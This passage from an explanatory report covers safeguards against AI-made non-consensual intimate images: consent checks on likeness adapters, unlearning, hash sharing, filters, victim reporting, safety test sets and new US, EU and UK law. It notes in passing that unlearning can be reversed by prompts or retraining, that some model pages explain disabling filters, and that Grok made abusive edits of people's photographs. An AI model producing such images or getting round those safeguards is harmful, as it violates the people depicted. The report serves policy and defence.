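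A similar test for likenesses could generate several portraits and compare them with photographs of famous people. It would miss private people, and covering them would require a database of everyone's face, which would create a serious privacy problem. A site could instead check whether an adapter keeps producing the same realistic face and, if so, ask the uploader for evidence of consent. This check would also flag some invented characters, so uploaders would need a way to appeal.

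Consent is easier to establish when a company knows its customers. Metaphysic told Portnoff that its contracts require film studios to obtain consent from the people depicted for the original data and anything derived from it. Its staff also review all the material. This works for a few studios but would be difficult for a site with thousands of anonymous uploaders, who could forge a signed form or a selfie.

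Even genuine consent may not cover every use of an adapter. A woman might agree to let a friend make portraits of her, and a stranger might then download the adapter and use it to make pornography of her. Consent to share an adapter therefore shouldn't be treated as consent to each intimate picture.

Developers can also make the base model harder to misuse. Kamachee and colleagues review methods for "unlearning", which trains a finished model to lose an ability such as drawing nudity. With most of these methods, clever prompts or a little further training can partly restore the ability. One newer method withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on explicit images while leaving the model able to learn from harmless ones. That is a useful obstacle to casual misuse, though someone patient could presumably keep training.

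### Repeat accounts and copied files

Suspending users after their first confirmed case could have prevented up to 45% of the Grok cases, but only if those users had stayed away. Invoke says it uses technical fingerprints to stop banned users from opening new accounts, but gives no figures on how often this works. CIR suggests that subscriptions help because billing details are harder to replace than an email address. Only six of the 20 most prolific Grok users in CIR's sample had joined in 2025, so most weren't using new, disposable accounts.

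Sites can share a file's hash, a short code that is practically unique to that file. Another site can then check for the file by comparing codes, without storing the file itself. Civitai blocks new uploads of models it has already banned and searches its collection daily for copies. Invoke uses a list from Thorn of models that people have verified as built for child sexual abuse material.

Wang and colleagues want sites to share such codes more widely, along with notices of removals, so that when one site bans a model, the others can remove their copies. This should help somewhat, because sites copy many models from each other and exact copies have the same code. But changing a file even slightly gives it a new code, and a site with no content policy has little reason to check the shared codes.

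Safeguards built into a model file are weaker still. Wang and colleagues found that few of the models they studied included a safety filter, and that some model pages explained how to switch one off. They therefore suggest that companies running models for customers put filters on their own servers, where users can't remove them. They found 3,930 listings for such models at two companies, so server filters would cover a lot of easy access, but they wouldn't affect people who run the models at home.

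### Reporting by victims

Victims can often identify non-consensual images that a detector can't, because they know whether they consented. But their reports only help if the platform acts on them. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 audit in which Qiwei and colleagues reported images on X. Over three weeks, X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, but it promptly removed those reported for copyright infringement. X could evidently remove images quickly, so the delay came from how it handled the nudity reports.

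Sites can also be slow to act on reports about models. According to Kamachee and colleagues, some likeness models stayed on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them. Civitai required people who reported an abusive model to show that it had produced the abusive content. A woman who finds an adapter of her face is unlikely to have such evidence, and shouldn't have to make sexual pictures of herself to get it.

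Digital fingerprints can spare victims from reporting the same image repeatedly. X told regulators that it works with StopNCII.org, which uses fingerprints to block known intimate images. But a new image made from the same photograph won't match the old fingerprint, and victims can't report images they don't know about.

### The cost of blocking too much

A nudity filter does not detect whether the person shown consented. Suppose that of a million requests, 200,000 are for lawful adult content and 10,000 are for explicit NCII. A perfect nudity filter would stop all the explicit NCII, but fewer than 5% of the requests it blocked would be abusive. It would also miss images that violate someone without showing nudity, such as AI Forensics' example of an image edited to remove a Muslim woman's hijab.

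| | The person agreed, or is invented | A real person did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Often lawful adult content | NCII |
| Not explicit | Ordinary pictures | Some abuse, but also news, satire and art |

This is the case for judging consent and explicitness separately. An explicitness filter treats everything in the top row the same, and requiring consent for every picture would do the same to the right-hand column and forbid political cartoons, since few politicians would agree to them. A better rule would require consent for pictures that sexualise or expose an identifiable person, and judge other pictures by whether they deceive, harass or demean. It would still be hard to decide what counts as exposure, as the hijab example shows.

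Safeguards can't fully exempt satire either, since someone who makes a sexual image of a politician can always call it a joke. Gorwa and Veale describe model-sharing sites struggling to write rules for political or satirical models, partly because one model can make both a fair caricature and a degrading fake. Filtering each image can distinguish the two better than banning the model.

Safeguards inside a model can make it worse for everyone who uses it. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 ways of removing explicit or violent content from image generators. The methods that removed more of this content often made the model's other pictures worse, so even an illustrator who never draws nudity could get worse results.

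Badly written laws can also block too much. Masnick (2026) argued on the technology blog Techdirt that Minnesota's new ban on nudification technology is so broad that it is "pretty clearly unconstitutional", although he thinks people should shun the apps it targets. In July, xAI, the company behind Grok, sued to block the law.

### Do safety tests resemble real requests?

The sets of prompts that researchers use to test image generators differ from real requests in important ways. Chen and colleagues ran four of them through an early version of Stable Diffusion, and three experts labelled each picture for nudity, violence and horror:

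| Test set | Prompts | Share of prompts rated highly toxic | Share of images labelled NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 4,703 | 1.5% | 41% |
| 4chan posts | 500 | 100% | 23% |
| Lexica | 404 | 1.2% | 54% |
| Templates | 30 | 10.5% | 76% |

The 4chan prompts were the most toxic but produced the fewest unsafe pictures, probably because many of them express opinions and describe little that a model could draw. A text filter that catches insults could do well on that set and still miss the calmly worded prompts that produce most of the unsafe pictures in the other sets.

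Across the four sets, 42% of the pictures were NSFW. At that rate, 99% of alarms from the detector in the earlier table would be correct, compared with 9% on a service where the true rate is 0.1%. Someone who tested the detector only on these sets would badly underestimate the share of its alarms that would be false on such a service.

All four sets also consist of text prompts, so they don't test edits of somebody's photograph. They don't include harmless requests that become abusive because the user has loaded an adapter trained on a colleague's face. A generator could pass all four tests and still make abusive edits to people's photographs, as Grok did.

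A more realistic test would use photographs of adult volunteers and mix abusive edits with harmless ones that look similar, such as swimwear advertisements or medical illustrations. It would keep the categories close to their real proportions to measure false alarms. Rare, severe abuse would need a separate test, because a realistic sample would contain almost none of it.

Because people can retrain open models, developers also need to test what those models can do after retraining. Kamachee and colleagues examined the published reports on ten popular open video models and found no mention of testing whether further training could add or restore the ability to generate sexual content. The developers may have done such tests without reporting them, but only one of the ten replied when the researchers asked.

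### What the law now requires

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish NCII, including AI-made images that could pass for real ones. Covered platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal rule, says platforms must remove copies too, in a notice reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how victims can complain if a platform misses the deadline. The removal duty begins only after someone has published an image and the victim has found it, so it doesn't require an image generator to refuse the original request.

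The European Union's new ban applies earlier, to the tools themselves. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited selling, providing or using an AI system to make realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or of that person in "sexually explicit activities" without explicit consent. The text, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), requires consent "for that generation or manipulation", so general permission to use someone's face seems not to be enough. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

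*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers must have adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. What counts as adequate is unsettled, and the European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

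The new ban's wording may leave out many of the pictures Grok made, because a picture that puts someone in a bikini or a tight costume sexualises them but may show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. X has a separate duty under the EU's platform law to assess and reduce risks from its service, but AI Forensics pointed out in January that this law did not cover Grok's own website and app. The new ban does not exempt standalone tools, so it should narrow that gap for explicit images.

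British law covers more types of clothing. CIR explains that it is a crime to share, without consent, AI-made images that show someone's genitals, breasts or buttocks, even if they are covered by underwear or visible through transparent or wet clothes. New offences also cover the tools used to make intimate images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on these offences, which suggests that they are in force or soon will be.

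Platforms in Britain have duties too. On 9 September, Ofcom (2026), the online safety regulator, warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes, so that deadline has probably passed. In November, Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced stricter rules on such material. The government's summary, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), says that platforms must remove users as soon as they share it. This makes account-level action a legal duty, so it is more important to confirm that an alarm is correct.

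England and Wales have also made it an offence to possess or publish some pornography because of what it shows, including certain images of strangulation, suffocation and simulated incest. The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) sets out the offences, and IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026) reports that they took effect on 6 November. A service operating there therefore can't rely on consent alone to decide which adult images to allow.
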